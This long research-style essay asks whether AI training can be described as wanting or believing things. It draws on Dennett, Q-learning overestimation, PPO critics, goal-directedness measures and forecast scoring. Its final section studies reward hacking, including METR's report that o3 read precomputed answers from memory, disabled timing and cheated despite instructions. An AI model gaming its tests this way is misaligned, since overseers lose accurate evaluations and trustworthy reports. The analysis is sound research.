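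If both premises hold, a biologist can explain why selection favoured a trait by saying that the trait was useful, and never has to say that selection wrongly took it to be useful. Von Bülow also rejects the design stance for natural selection, because nobody designed it. He proposes a simpler "selection stance", in which we treat a process as persistently favouring some quality, along with whatever promotes that quality, and assume that it makes progress in the long run. We still need the higher stances to work out what promotes the quality, such as why a feigned broken wing fools a predator, but we apply them to the bird and the predator, not to selection.

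He calls his arguments "at best persuasive, not compelling" and isn't sure whether the selection stance is a stance in Dennett's sense or just an abstract theory. But he thinks it also applies to genetic algorithms and to operant conditioning, in which an animal repeats behaviour that brought it something good. Reinforcement learning closely resembles operant conditioning, while gradient descent on labelled examples fits less well. Still, the stance's assumption of long-run progress is close to what experimenters found at the edge of stability.

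The first premise may be too strict. We also mention beliefs to explain what someone doesn't know. For example, two card players with the same aim will play differently if one has seen the other's hand. Similarly, gradient descent uses information about the loss only near the current parameters. But "each update depends only on the local slope" conveys this just as well without mentioning beliefs. The second premise matters more, and there are several places in training to look for a stable false belief.

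### Noise, slopes and running averages

The gradient from a random batch is only an estimate and can point the wrong way. If the true slope is +1, but half of the examples give +4 and the other half give −2, an optimizer that uses one example at a time moves the wrong way half of the time. As long as the slopes stay the same, though, the chance that it has moved the wrong way overall after 100 updates is less than one in a thousand. The computer discards each estimate after using it. These errors are hunches in von Bülow's sense, and they cancel out for the same reason that lightning strikes do.

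Gradient descent could also be said to assume that the slope continues, but the design stance describes this better. At θ = 1 in the example above, the slope is 1, and the update moves θ by 2.5 as if the slope would stay at 1 all the way. This assumption is false, raises the loss and never goes away, so it looks like the stable false belief that von Bülow says we won't find. But it is part of the update rule and stays the same whatever the data look like, so it can't change in response to evidence either. We can take the design stance here because training, unlike natural selection, has designers, who chose a step size that was too large for this loss.

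The accuracy of extrapolating from the current point also varies during a run. Meterez and colleagues replaced the real loss with a bowl-shaped approximation at various points in training and measured how long it predicted the fall in loss to within 10 per cent. An approximation made one tenth of the way through training stayed that accurate for at most 0.3 per cent of the run. One made nine tenths of the way through stayed that accurate for 8 to 10 per cent of the run, and 10 per cent was the longest span they tested.

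A quantity that the optimizer stores and revises is a better candidate for a belief. Adam, which many developers use to train language models, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients and takes larger steps where this average is small. Meterez and colleagues describe how, while a rare word is absent from the data, the gradients for its parameters are zero and the running average shrinks towards zero. When the word comes back, Adam divides a normal gradient by a tiny number, and the loss can spike. We could say that Adam "expected" small gradients and was wrong. The outdated average explains the error, but new gradients soon correct it, so it too is closer to a hunch than a belief.

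### Value estimates

Von Bülow's second premise is false for some reinforcement learning algorithms, which estimate how much reward will follow from a situation or action and use these estimates to determine how to change the parameters.

In the simplest case, a learner stops trying an action. Suppose action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 2, but after one unlucky attempt the estimate for B is 0. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate will choose A from then on, so it will never collect the data that would correct the estimate for B. To explain its choice, we have to say that it mistook A for the better action, which is the kind of explanation that von Bülow thought natural selection would never require. Developers expect such mistakes, so they usually make these learners try actions at random some of the time.

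Random exploration doesn't remove another error, which arises in an algorithm called Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the total reward that will follow each action. To update one of these estimates, it adds the reward just received to the highest estimate among the actions available next, usually after discounting the latter a little. Suppose two actions are available next, both really worth 0, and each has an estimate of +1 or −1 with equal chance. Both estimates are right on average. But in three of the four equally likely combinations at least one of them is +1, so the average of the highest estimate is

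(1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5

Noise in the gradient cancels out because it is as likely to push one way as the other. Errors in Q-learning can build up instead, because the algorithm takes the maximum of its value estimates, which favors those that are too high. Suppose ten actions are each worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The highest estimate will then average 0.998. This inflated value feeds into the estimate for the previous action, and then into the one before that.

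Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that errors from any source can cause this bias. They found overestimates in all 49 games they tested with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. They changed the algorithm so that one set of parameters picks the best next action and another estimates its value. In the example with two actions, fully independent estimates would bring the average back to 0, because an action that one set overestimates by chance is no more likely to be overestimated by the other. With everything else the same, the median score across the games rose from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent of a human tester's, and the score on Asterix rose from about 6,000 to 15,150.

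This is good evidence that the false estimates explained much of the poor play, because van Hasselt and colleagues changed only how the algorithm calculated them. The link doesn't hold in every game. DQN played Pong well even though its estimates were too high, and on Centipede the corrected algorithm scored about half as much as the original.

More experience does not guarantee that such errors will disappear when a network has to approximate the estimates. Standard theorems guarantee convergence to the right values if the learner keeps a separate estimate for every action in every situation and goes on trying them all. With approximation, overestimation can lead to inferior behaviour however long training lasts, as in the 1993 examples by Thrun and Schwartz that van Hasselt and colleagues cite. The correction has a similar weakness. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows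 that, with approximation errors, it can have several points at which further updates hardly change the estimates.

In Q-learning, the network that holds the estimates is also the trained model, which uses them to choose its moves, so the false belief may belong to the model and not to the training process. Other algorithms hold the estimates in a critic, a separate network that estimates value during training and that the finished model doesn't need. The best known for language models is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. A language model often gets its reward only at the end of a long response, so PPO uses the critic to judge the steps along the way. If the critic values the situation before a step at 0.5 and after it at 0.8, the update can make that step more probable, even if the step did nothing to improve the chance of success.

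Researchers who train language models in this way often attribute failures to errors in the critic's estimates. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) examines models that were meant to write long chains of reasoning but wrote shorter and shorter responses as training went on. It traces the collapse to a critic whose initial estimates were biased, which made the updates favour earlier parts of the response over later ones. The remedy was to train the critic on responses from a fixed model before using it. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a critic with random initial parameters made the model's behaviour collapse immediately, and either a warm-up period or a better starting value for the critic's estimates prevented this. A critic might correct such an error later, but by then the updates have damaged the model.

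Other errors last longer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that critics for language models systematically fail to capture how the chance of success changes within a response, and that critic training that reduces this error also improves the model's reasoning.

### When "wants" says more than "approximately minimizes"

The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour that something has because a process selected it for an outcome from behaviour guided by predictions about the outcome. Gradient descent on a fixed loss makes no such predictions beyond extending the local slope. The experiments support no more than the claim that it approximately minimizes the loss, through small changes and over long enough stretches. Saying that training "wants" lower loss adds only the suggestion that it would find another way if the first one were blocked, which is the any-means reading.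 The same applies to REINFORCE in its basic form, with "increases the reward" in place of "minimizes the loss", because it scores finished responses and doesn't estimate what they are worth in advance.

Attributing beliefs to training is useful for Q-learning and PPO in a way that it isn't for gradient descent alone. If we know that a critic overrates some kind of step, we can predict that training will make that step more common for a while, even though it earns no extra reward. "Training approximately maximizes reward" would lead us to expect the opposite. The correct prediction has the form of Dennett's recipe: training does what would increase the reward if its estimates were correct. An engineer could reach the same prediction by following the update rule and calling the critic's output an estimate, so the word "belief" isn't indispensable. But it lets us predict the direction of a mistake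 without working through the network's parameters.

"Wants" therefore applies to less of current language model training than one might expect. The first stage, word prediction, involves no value estimates. For the reinforcement learning that follows, *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that many developers have switched from PPO-style methods to methods without a critic, because an accurate critic is difficult and expensive to train at this scale.

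## How to tell whether the attribution predicts anything extra

An engineer who expects the next model to beat an untrained one because "training wants a high score" will usually be right, but a colleague who simply notes that every earlier model did so will be right just as often, with less thought. A correct forecast therefore doesn't show that attributing a goal to training helped. To find out whether it did, we can compare forecasting methods on four measures.

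Accuracy is the probability a forecaster gave to what then happened. Resources are the computation, data and thought the forecaster needs before answering. Range is the variety of training runs for which a method gives an answer. Advantage is how much a method improves on a rival the forecaster has named, in accuracy, resources needed or range. If no rival is named, we can't tell how well the forecaster would have predicted without attributing a goal to the training process.

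### Trading accuracy for brevity

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explained why a less accurate description can be the better one to use. He printed six rectangles, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, which produced five black bars, but it also changed some dots at random. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. "Ten black, ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88 ..." takes fewer if there are few exceptions. One rectangle had so many random changes that this method saved nothing. Dennett defines a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone can think of that description.

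People often don't need to predict the exceptions to a pattern. Dennett imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern, expects many errors and allows for them when choosing odds. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and errs only about 5 per cent of the time, but each prediction takes him much more work. Jones may get just as rich, because he can place more bets. Both patterns are real, and choosing between them depends on how much errors matter and how much calculation one can do. By contrast, Dennett noted that nobody has got rich by betting on astrology's elaborate patterns, "only by selling the patterns to others".

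"Training wants a high score" is a pattern like Jones's. A few wrong forecasts don't refute it if the forecaster allowed for them in advance, and it can be worth using even when a method that takes more work would be right more often.

### A being that could compute everything

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to judging whether something has beliefs and desires by whether attributing them helps predict its behavior. If Martians could predict everything people do from the motions of subatomic particles, they would not need the intentional stance. It seems, then, that people would have beliefs only from the point of view of observers too limited to do the physics.

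Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real, objective pattern. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they might not see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had about the same effect on the market.

The reply shows that there are regularities at a coarser level than physics, but not that only talk of goals can capture them. Hanada's ball, which stood for a model's parameters, will come to rest in a hollow, and anyone can predict this without calculating its path or supposing that the ball wants to be there.

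A being that could compute any training run in its head would know the final parameters of each run, but it might not notice that runs with different starting parameters all produced models that print the expected answers. We could describe what those runs have in common as "training wants a high score" or, without mentioning an agent, as "training approximately maximizes the score." So the regularity can be objective even if the intentional stance has no advantage over a plainer summary.

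### A short rule with an expensive result

We take the intentional stance toward people partly because nobody knows the state of a person's brain in enough detail to calculate what they will do. Developers know the whole mechanism of training, but they usually can't work out its result without doing the run.

The closest parallel in Dennett is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next moment. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it turns off or stays off. This rule is the entire physics of the grid, and anyone can apply it without error. In principle, a computer built out of such cells could play chess. Predicting the computer's next chess move from the rule would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of moments. Someone who knows that the cells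 are playing chess can look for a good move instead.

In such cases the mechanism is already known, so the intentional stance is useful only if it saves computation or gives forecasts for runs that nobody has set up yet. Dennett generally trusts predictions from the physical stance most, then those from the design stance, then those from the intentional stance, but he adds that the greater power comes with "a loss of portability" and a usually unbearable amount of computing.

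Training is harder to forecast than chess in one way, because a chess player can see the legal moves and judge which are good, but nobody can list the models that a training run might reach. A forecaster who asks which model would score highly may therefore miss the best one or choose one that the updates will never come near.

### Rival ways to forecast a training run

The most accurate alternative to predicting from the attribution is to do the training run. This takes as much compute as the run the forecaster wanted to predict, and because the starting parameters and batches vary randomly, one run doesn't show for certain what the next will do. Developers can train a smaller model with less compute, but they then have to assume that the large model will turn out the same way.

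A theory of the update rule can give precise forecasts without a full run. For the one-parameter model, a step size of 0.3 will fail because it exceeds the limit of 2 divided by the curvature. The central flow predicts the smoothed path of a real network, although computing it also takes work. These theories describe how the loss, the curvature and the parameters change, but they don't directly predict whether a model that writes programs will learn to cheat its tests.

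Past runs provide a base rate, which is the share of comparable runs that had the outcome in question. The base rate takes almost no effort to calculate if somebody kept records. It is useless for a new kind of run, and people can disagree about which earlier runs are comparable.

The statement that training approximately minimizes the loss, or approximately maximizes the reward, is as easy to apply as the intentional stance and covers the same runs, so it is the hardest alternative to improve on. Both lead us to expect a falling loss and a model that scores well, so these results don't favor either one. A useful test needs a case where the two lead to different predictions, such as training with a critic that overrates some kind of step.

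### An invented record of ten runs

To compare forecasters, we need a measure of accuracy. A common choice is the logarithmic score, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and adds it up over all the forecasts. A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are worse. Confident mistakes lower the score the most. For example, giving a probability of 0.01 to an event that then occurs lowers it by 4.6 nats, the unit of the score.

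The following example is invented. Developers train a model to write programs ten times, with some differences between the set-ups, and in six of the runs the model learns a loophole, a way to pass the tests without solving the problems. Anna asked what training would do if it wanted a high score, and she gave the loophole a probability of 0.7 before each run. Ben noticed how rarely the untrained model writes a program that exploits the loophole, and he gave it 0.2. Their scores are

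Anna: 6 × ln 0.7 + 4 × ln 0.3 = −6.96

Ben: 6 × ln 0.2 + 4 × ln 0.8 = −10.55

Anna beats Ben by 3.59 nats. Since *e* to the power of 3.59 is about 36, her forecasts gave this record of ten runs about 36 times the probability that his did. If we had thought the two methods equally credible beforehand, we should now favor hers by about 36 to 1.

Anna's apparent evidence for the intentional stance comes from comparing her with only one rival, Ben. Suppose a third forecaster, Carl, knows nothing about the mechanism and has no view about goals, but has records showing that 60 per cent of earlier runs produced a loophole. He forecasts 0.6 every time and scores −6.73, which is better than both Anna and Ben. Forecasting 0.5 every time would have scored −6.93, still slightly better than Anna.

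Carl's lead over Anna is small, and ten runs are far too few to separate 0.6 from 0.7. If the true rate were 0.6, Carl would gain about 0.02 nats per run on average, so he would need about 160 runs to build a lead as large as Anna's over Ben. If he had calculated 0.6 from these ten runs after they ended, it would not be a forecast, and it would score better than any other fixed number only because it was fitted to them.

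Anna could beat the base rate by predicting which runs will have the loophole. Suppose the model could see the expected answers in six of the ten set-ups, and she gave the loophole a probability of 0.8 in those six and 0.3 in the other four. If it appeared in five of the six and one of the four, she would score −5.00, and her forecasts would have made the results about 5.6 times as probable as Carl's did. Carl could catch up if he had enough records to keep a separate base rate for each kind of set-up. Anna's approach would then keep its advantage only for set-ups too new to have any records.

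*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of comparison into a formal measure. It defines goal-directedness as how much better behaviour can be predicted by assuming that something pursues a given goal with some degree of competence than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Predicting the mouse from its goal scores −0.50 nats per choice on average, and guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69, the highest possible value for a choice between two options.

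The measure also accounts for how easy the goal is. In a grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four and examined the best behaviour for each size. The larger the region, the less evidence the behaviour gave that it was aimed at the stated goal, because more ways of behaving would have done well. Similarly, if almost any trained model would pass a test, a pass is poor evidence that training aims at passing. But random guessing is a weak baseline for someone forecasting training, who can usually consult past runs.

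### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues used similar arithmetic to choose between two ways of describing a system. They had a triangle move around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the "agent" description, the triangle's goal is one of the balloons, and it takes a best step towards it except for some proportion of errors. In the "device" description, a table determines each move from the kind of cell in front of the triangle and its last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, the table has 24 entries and can be filled in more than 10¹⁴ ways.

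Nobody tells the observer which balloon or which table is the right one. The method therefore averages over all the goals and error rates to get the probability of the observed moves if the triangle is an agent, *M*(agent), and averages over all the tables in the same way to get *M*(device). If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

probability of agent = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device))

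The table gives the logarithmic scores without their minus signs, so the description with the lower number wins.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | 83.53 | 72.04 |
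| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by odds of more than 900 to 1. The slow route to the blue balloon also favours an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. The random walk fits both descriptions badly, but the device is the more likely explanation, with a probability of 0.92.

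Two of the results depend heavily on which goals the observer allowed and whether agents could switch between them. The triangle that changed balloons scores 30.30 as an agent only if agents may switch goals along the way. Otherwise it scores 92.14, which is worse than the device score. The comparison also never tested whether the triangle following the walls "wants to avoid walls", because this was not among the four goals.

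Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that the method had been tried only in small gridworlds. They compare two ways a behaviour could arise: someone picks a reward at random and finds near-optimal behaviour for it, or someone picks the behaviour itself at random. The score is the behaviour's probability in the first case divided by its probability in the second. They trained classifiers to estimate such ratios and extended the idea to language models with 7 billion parameters. Like the work of Orseau and colleagues, this work concerns how a finished system behaves.

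If we applied the comparison to the training process by treating each update as a move, the device description would easily win. The update rule is short and, together with the data and the current parameters, determines every update exactly, while "training wants lower loss" is compatible with any change that would lower the loss. The rule has such a large advantage because the comparison penalizes long descriptions but ignores the time needed to compute anything from them.

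Orseau and colleagues also discuss a version that penalizes computing time. They warn that if devices are penalized for their computation while agents plan without penalty, everything may look like an agent, and they suggest handicapping agents to compensate. They give one possible handicap as an example, but the mathematics doesn't determine how large it should be. So whether training is classified as an agent or a device depends largely on how heavily the observer penalizes computation.

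### Every system fits some goal

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved a result that makes it harder to recognize an agent by its behaviour. They describe a system by the probabilities of its outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. To attribute beliefs and a goal to the system, an observer imagines an environment that represents what the system believes, and marks some events in it as success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximizes the probability that success occurs at least once in that environment. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one.

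On this definition, every system has a permissible attribution, because the observer can always choose a goal whose success no behaviour could affect, which makes all behaviour equally good. A stricter observer might demand a goal for which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues proved that a system passes this test exactly when it is deterministic. Random behaviour fails because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do equally well. Any deterministic behaviour passes because the observer can imagine an environment where a single departure from it makes success permanently impossible.

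Gradient descent is deterministic once the order of the batches is fixed, so we can attribute to it the goal of making exactly the updates it makes. No other process would serve this goal as well, so gradient descent passes the test. But the attribution predicts nothing extra, just as saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do.

Requiring an attribution to stay consistent over time doesn't rule out such cases. McGregor and colleagues showed that if an attribution fits a system now, an updated version will fit after the next input. The updated beliefs are those of someone who has learned from the input and assumes that success hasn't happened yet. This can fail for systems with limited memory.

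McGregor and colleagues point out that this result challenges Orseau and colleagues, because it means that being optimal for some goal is not a special feature an observer could look for. The gridworld tests avoid the problem because they allowed only four goals, fixed in advance. MacDermott and colleagues protect their measure from it by considering goals about the state of the world and excluding the system's own actions. They mention penalizing complicated goals as an alternative.

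McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to judge which of the many permissible attributions is better or more natural. It does not capture Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect the answer lies in the limits on what a system can compute or remember. The framework also cannot distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

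*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internal states. Even if this is right, anyone can check whether Anna's forecasts scored better than Carl's. People still have to choose which outcome to forecast and which rival to compare against, and they may disagree about whether success would make the goal real.

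### Goals chosen after the result

Attributing to training the goal of making exactly the updates that gradient descent makes doesn't help a forecaster, because she would have to know the updates before she could state the goal. More ordinary goals can be just as unhelpful. Suppose an engineer sees that a model prints the expected answers instead of solving the problems, and says that training wanted a high score and took the easiest route. If the model had solved the problems, she could have said that solving them was the easiest route. If it had learned nothing, she could have said that training hadn't found a route yet. The goal fits all three results because she decides what it implies only after seeing the result.

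Each of the ten invented runs either has the loophole or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records. Someone who invents a different goal for each record can always find one that fits perfectly, with a score of 0. But before the runs, she would have had to spread her confidence over all 1,024 goals. If she gave each the same weight, her score would be ln(1/1,024) = −6.93, the same as the coin's. Dennett made the same point about his rectangles. The single letter F looks like a very short description of one of them, but a system with a name for every possible rectangle needs names up to 900 bits long.

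Explaining away failures has a similar effect. Dennett allows a forecaster to treat some failures as noise, as Jones does, and forecasts made at 0.7 should fail about three times in ten anyway. Dennett also gives an example of a defence that goes too far: a woman didn't believe the gun was loaded, because she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, because of some fantasy, and so on. An engineer does the same if she answers each failed forecast by adding another goal or obstacle.

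To avoid this, she should write down before the run the score she thinks training wants to raise, the routes to it she thinks are open, a probability for the outcome, and the rival account whose predictions she hopes to beat. "The model will print the expected answers" is a real forecast if she makes it before a program that does so has appeared in a batch.

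## Loopholes in the reward: where the attribution predicts well

Treating training as if it wants a high score leads to one prediction with a good record. If a behaviour scores better than the one the designers intended, and training can reach it, we should expect training to produce it. Researchers call this reward hacking. An engineer can often tell from how the reward is calculated whether a loophole would score better, but not whether training can reach it.

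In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) predicted that learning systems would exploit loopholes in their rewards, years before language models began to cheat on programming tests. They imagined an office-cleaning robot that might close its eyes if rewarded for seeing no mess, or make a mess first if rewarded for cleaning it up. They expected such behaviour to become more common as learning systems and their environments grew more complex, partly because complicated systems have more bugs and more ways to exploit them.

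They used openly intentional language, writing that a machine learning system "would like to find any way it can" to exploit faults in the reward. But the prediction doesn't require the robot to want anything.

### Predicted in general, explained afterwards in particular

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues mentioned an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a circuit for keeping time and instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby PC. Joel Lehman and colleagues later collected many such stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, researchers scored evolving programs by comparing their output with a file of correct answers, and a program got a perfect score by deleting the file and printing nothing.

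These stories show that loopholes turn up in many kinds of optimization, but not how often. Researchers told them because the results were surprising, and nobody collects the experiments in which nothing odd happened. The surprise also means the researchers hadn't predicted these loopholes, however obvious they looked later.

The best-known early case in reinforcement learning is a boat in the video game CoastRunners. Most people who play the game try to finish the race, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei say they had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing. The trained boat instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

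Amodei had co-written the general prediction six months earlier. He knew that rewards have loopholes but still included the game in a benchmark for racing. To foresee the boat's behaviour, someone would have had to ask how to get the most points without caring about the race, and notice that the targets reappear quickly enough to make circling worthwhile.

An engineer could also have found the fault without imagining anyone who wants points. As Google DeepMind (2020) explained, the points for targets were a shaping reward, an extra reward for progress towards the real objective. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each position has a value and the player earns only the difference in value between one position and the next. Ignoring discounting, a boat that returned to where it started would earn nothing overall under such a scheme,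 whereas in CoastRunners every lap of the lagoon earned more points.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is closer to a real forecast. Its small grid environments each have a reward that the learning algorithm receives and a hidden measure of what the designers want. Where these differed, two standard algorithms learned to get a high reward but did badly on the hidden measure. The paper calls this failure "to be expected", since neither algorithm had any mechanism for avoiding it. However, the researchers had planted the loopholes themselves, so the experiment tests what happens in training when a loophole is within easy reach, not whether people can spot one in a reward they wrote in good faith.

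### How long a rare loophole takes to win

Suppose a model responds to programming problems in one of two ways. It can try to solve the problem, which earns 0.3 on average because most attempts fail, or it can use a loophole, which earns 0.9. Each behaviour has one parameter. The softmax function turns the parameters into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact update for each behaviour's parameter:

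change in parameter = step size × probability × (reward − average reward)

If the loophole starts with a probability of 0.01, the average reward is 0.306. With a step size of 1, the loophole's parameter rises by 0.01 × 0.594, or about 0.006, and the other parameter falls by the same amount. The loophole's probability rises only to about 0.0101. As with the rare correct response in the earlier example, a low probability makes the update small, so a loophole spreads slowly until it becomes more common.

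If the steps are small, we can add them up to find how long the loophole takes to reach even odds. With a starting probability of *p* and a difference in reward of *g*, the answer is

time = [1/*p* − 1/(1 − *p*) + 2 ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)] / 2*g*

One unit of time corresponds to 100 updates with a step size of 0.01. With *g* = 0.6, the results are:

| Starting probability of the loophole | Time to even odds |
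|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 844 |
| 0 | never |

The starting probability matters more than the difference in reward. Halving the difference doubles the wait, but dividing the starting probability by ten, from 0.01 to 0.001, makes it more than nine times as long. Most of that longer wait would look uneventful, because the loophole's probability takes about 754 of the 844 units to reach even 0.01, and the average reward rises only from 0.3006 to 0.306 in that time.

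Someone who reasons that training wants a high score would predict the loophole in every row of the table. That prediction would be right about the direction in the first three rows, though it would give no timing, and wrong in the last. A softmax never gives a behaviour a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has much the same effect. If a behaviour has a probability of one in a trillion per response, the chance that it appears even once in a run of a billion responses is about one in a thousand.

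### Luck and competing loopholes

The calculation assumes the exact gradient, but in practice the optimizer estimates it from the model's responses. Suppose it applies basic REINFORCE after each response, with a step size of 1. Proper solutions also earn some reward, so each one makes the intended behaviour slightly more probable and the loophole slightly less. If the loophole starts with a probability of 0.001 and doesn't appear in the first thousand responses, its probability falls to about 0.0006. A single response that uses it then multiplies its odds by about six. Two runs with the same reward and starting parameters can therefore differ greatly in when the loophole takes over. Subtracting the average reward from each score removes the downward drift, but chance still determines when the first response that uses the loophole appears.

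*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) studies sampled updates in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options and its choice doesn't affect what comes next. It proves that the learner's expected reward approaches the best possible one, but that in some problems the time this takes is at least proportional to one divided by the best option's starting probability. So the end-state reading is right about these simple problems if training lasts long enough, but that can take far longer than any developer would wait.

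With three behaviours, training can first lead to a loophole that isn't the highest-scoring one. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the model is close to the best behaviour after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it takes more than 7,000. In the swapped case, the first update raises the parameter of the second-best behaviour more than four times as much as that of the best, because the model does it more often. Once the second-best behaviour dominates, the average reward is nearly 0.9. The best behaviour then gains probability slowly, because it is still rare and its reward is only about 0.1 above the average. An engineer who had correctly worked out the highest-scoring loophole would therefore see the model use a different one for thousands of updates.

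The delay also depends on the algorithm. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei, 2026) changes the update to give more weight to actions that were both improbable and better than average. For bandit problems, Mei proves that a limiting version of this method escapes from a poor behaviour in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the initial ratio of probabilities. The proof doesn't carry over to every model where behaviours share parameters, as in a neural network, but the method still recovered from bad starts faster than the standard one in a neural-network test on images of digits. Both algorithms are set up to increase the same reward, so "training wants a high score" gives the same forecast for both, even though one might find a rare loophole long before the other.

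Longer tasks give a model more chances to find a loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let language models play series of text games with loopholes whose use could be checked. Three of the five models used a loophole, often only after several wins and losses, and once a model had used one, it almost always did so again. The models' parameters did not change during these games, since each model was reacting to its own record of earlier games. But if such a series were part of a training run, a loophole found late in the series could earn a high reward, and the resulting updates could make the model more likely to use it from the first game on.

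### When the reward comes from another model

A programmer's test has a limited number of rules, and an engineer can read them. Developers often want to reward qualities that no one can put into a rule, such as helpfulness, so they train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a response. When the reward model mistakenly gives a bad response a high score, that mistake is a loophole, even though no one wrote it.

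As optimization against such a model gets stronger, true quality can rise at first and then fall. Suppose a reward model rates responses correctly from 0 to 9, with all values equally likely, except that one response in a thousand is worthless but gets a 10. We draw *n* responses and keep the one with the highest score. The average true quality of the kept response is 9*n*/(*n* + 1), the expected best of *n* normal responses, multiplied by 0.999 to the power of *n*, the chance that no worthless one is among them. This is 4.5 for one response, 8.1 for ten, about 8.5 for thirty and 3.3 for a thousand, while the reward model's average score keeps rising.

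In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and optimized responses against smaller reward models trained on its ratings. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimization. Amodei and his co-authors had already listed this problem, both as the danger of learned rewards and under Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. Someone who treats training as wanting the reward model's approval will expect these scores to diverge from the large model's, but needs measurements to tell when.

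She may not be able to say what the loophole will be, either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to give its models a "nerdy" personality, and it scored responses that mentioned such creatures higher than similar ones that didn't. The trained models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used their outputs to train new models, which strengthened the habit. This fits "training wants a high score", but only after the fact. Nobody thinking about how to sound nerdy would have guessed goblins first. Comparing the reward model's scores for responses with and without them would have exposed the fault, but someone would have had to think of making that comparison.

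### Measured rates in language models

Since 2025, researchers have counted how often language models use loopholes, which addresses one weakness of the earlier stories. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its tests of OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled the timing mechanism.

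METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different. The first explanation fits Anna's assumption, in the invented record of ten runs, that loopholes are more likely when the model can see how the score is calculated.

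Telling the model not to cheat made little difference. In figures that Rogero reprints, o3 planned to cheat on one task in 80 per cent of 20 runs, and the rate was the same when the prompt asked it not to. When the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had likely intended, the rate was 95 per cent. People who did METR's tasks earned money for high scores and could have cheated too, but METR knows of only one who did so in this way. We can't predict how people will get a high score just from knowing that they want one, because they also want other things, such as not to be cheats. The reward in a training run doesn't include such other goals unless the developers add them.

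These results are about trained models, so they are only indirect evidence about the training process. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in the tests, so its cheating is evidence of what earned reward in training. In many runs of one task, the model wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest, although the task didn't provide any. This couldn't raise its score. It makes sense as a habit left over from training tasks in which the answers were available, but METR, which didn't see the training, offers this only as a possibility. Whether such a model values reward itself is a separate question.

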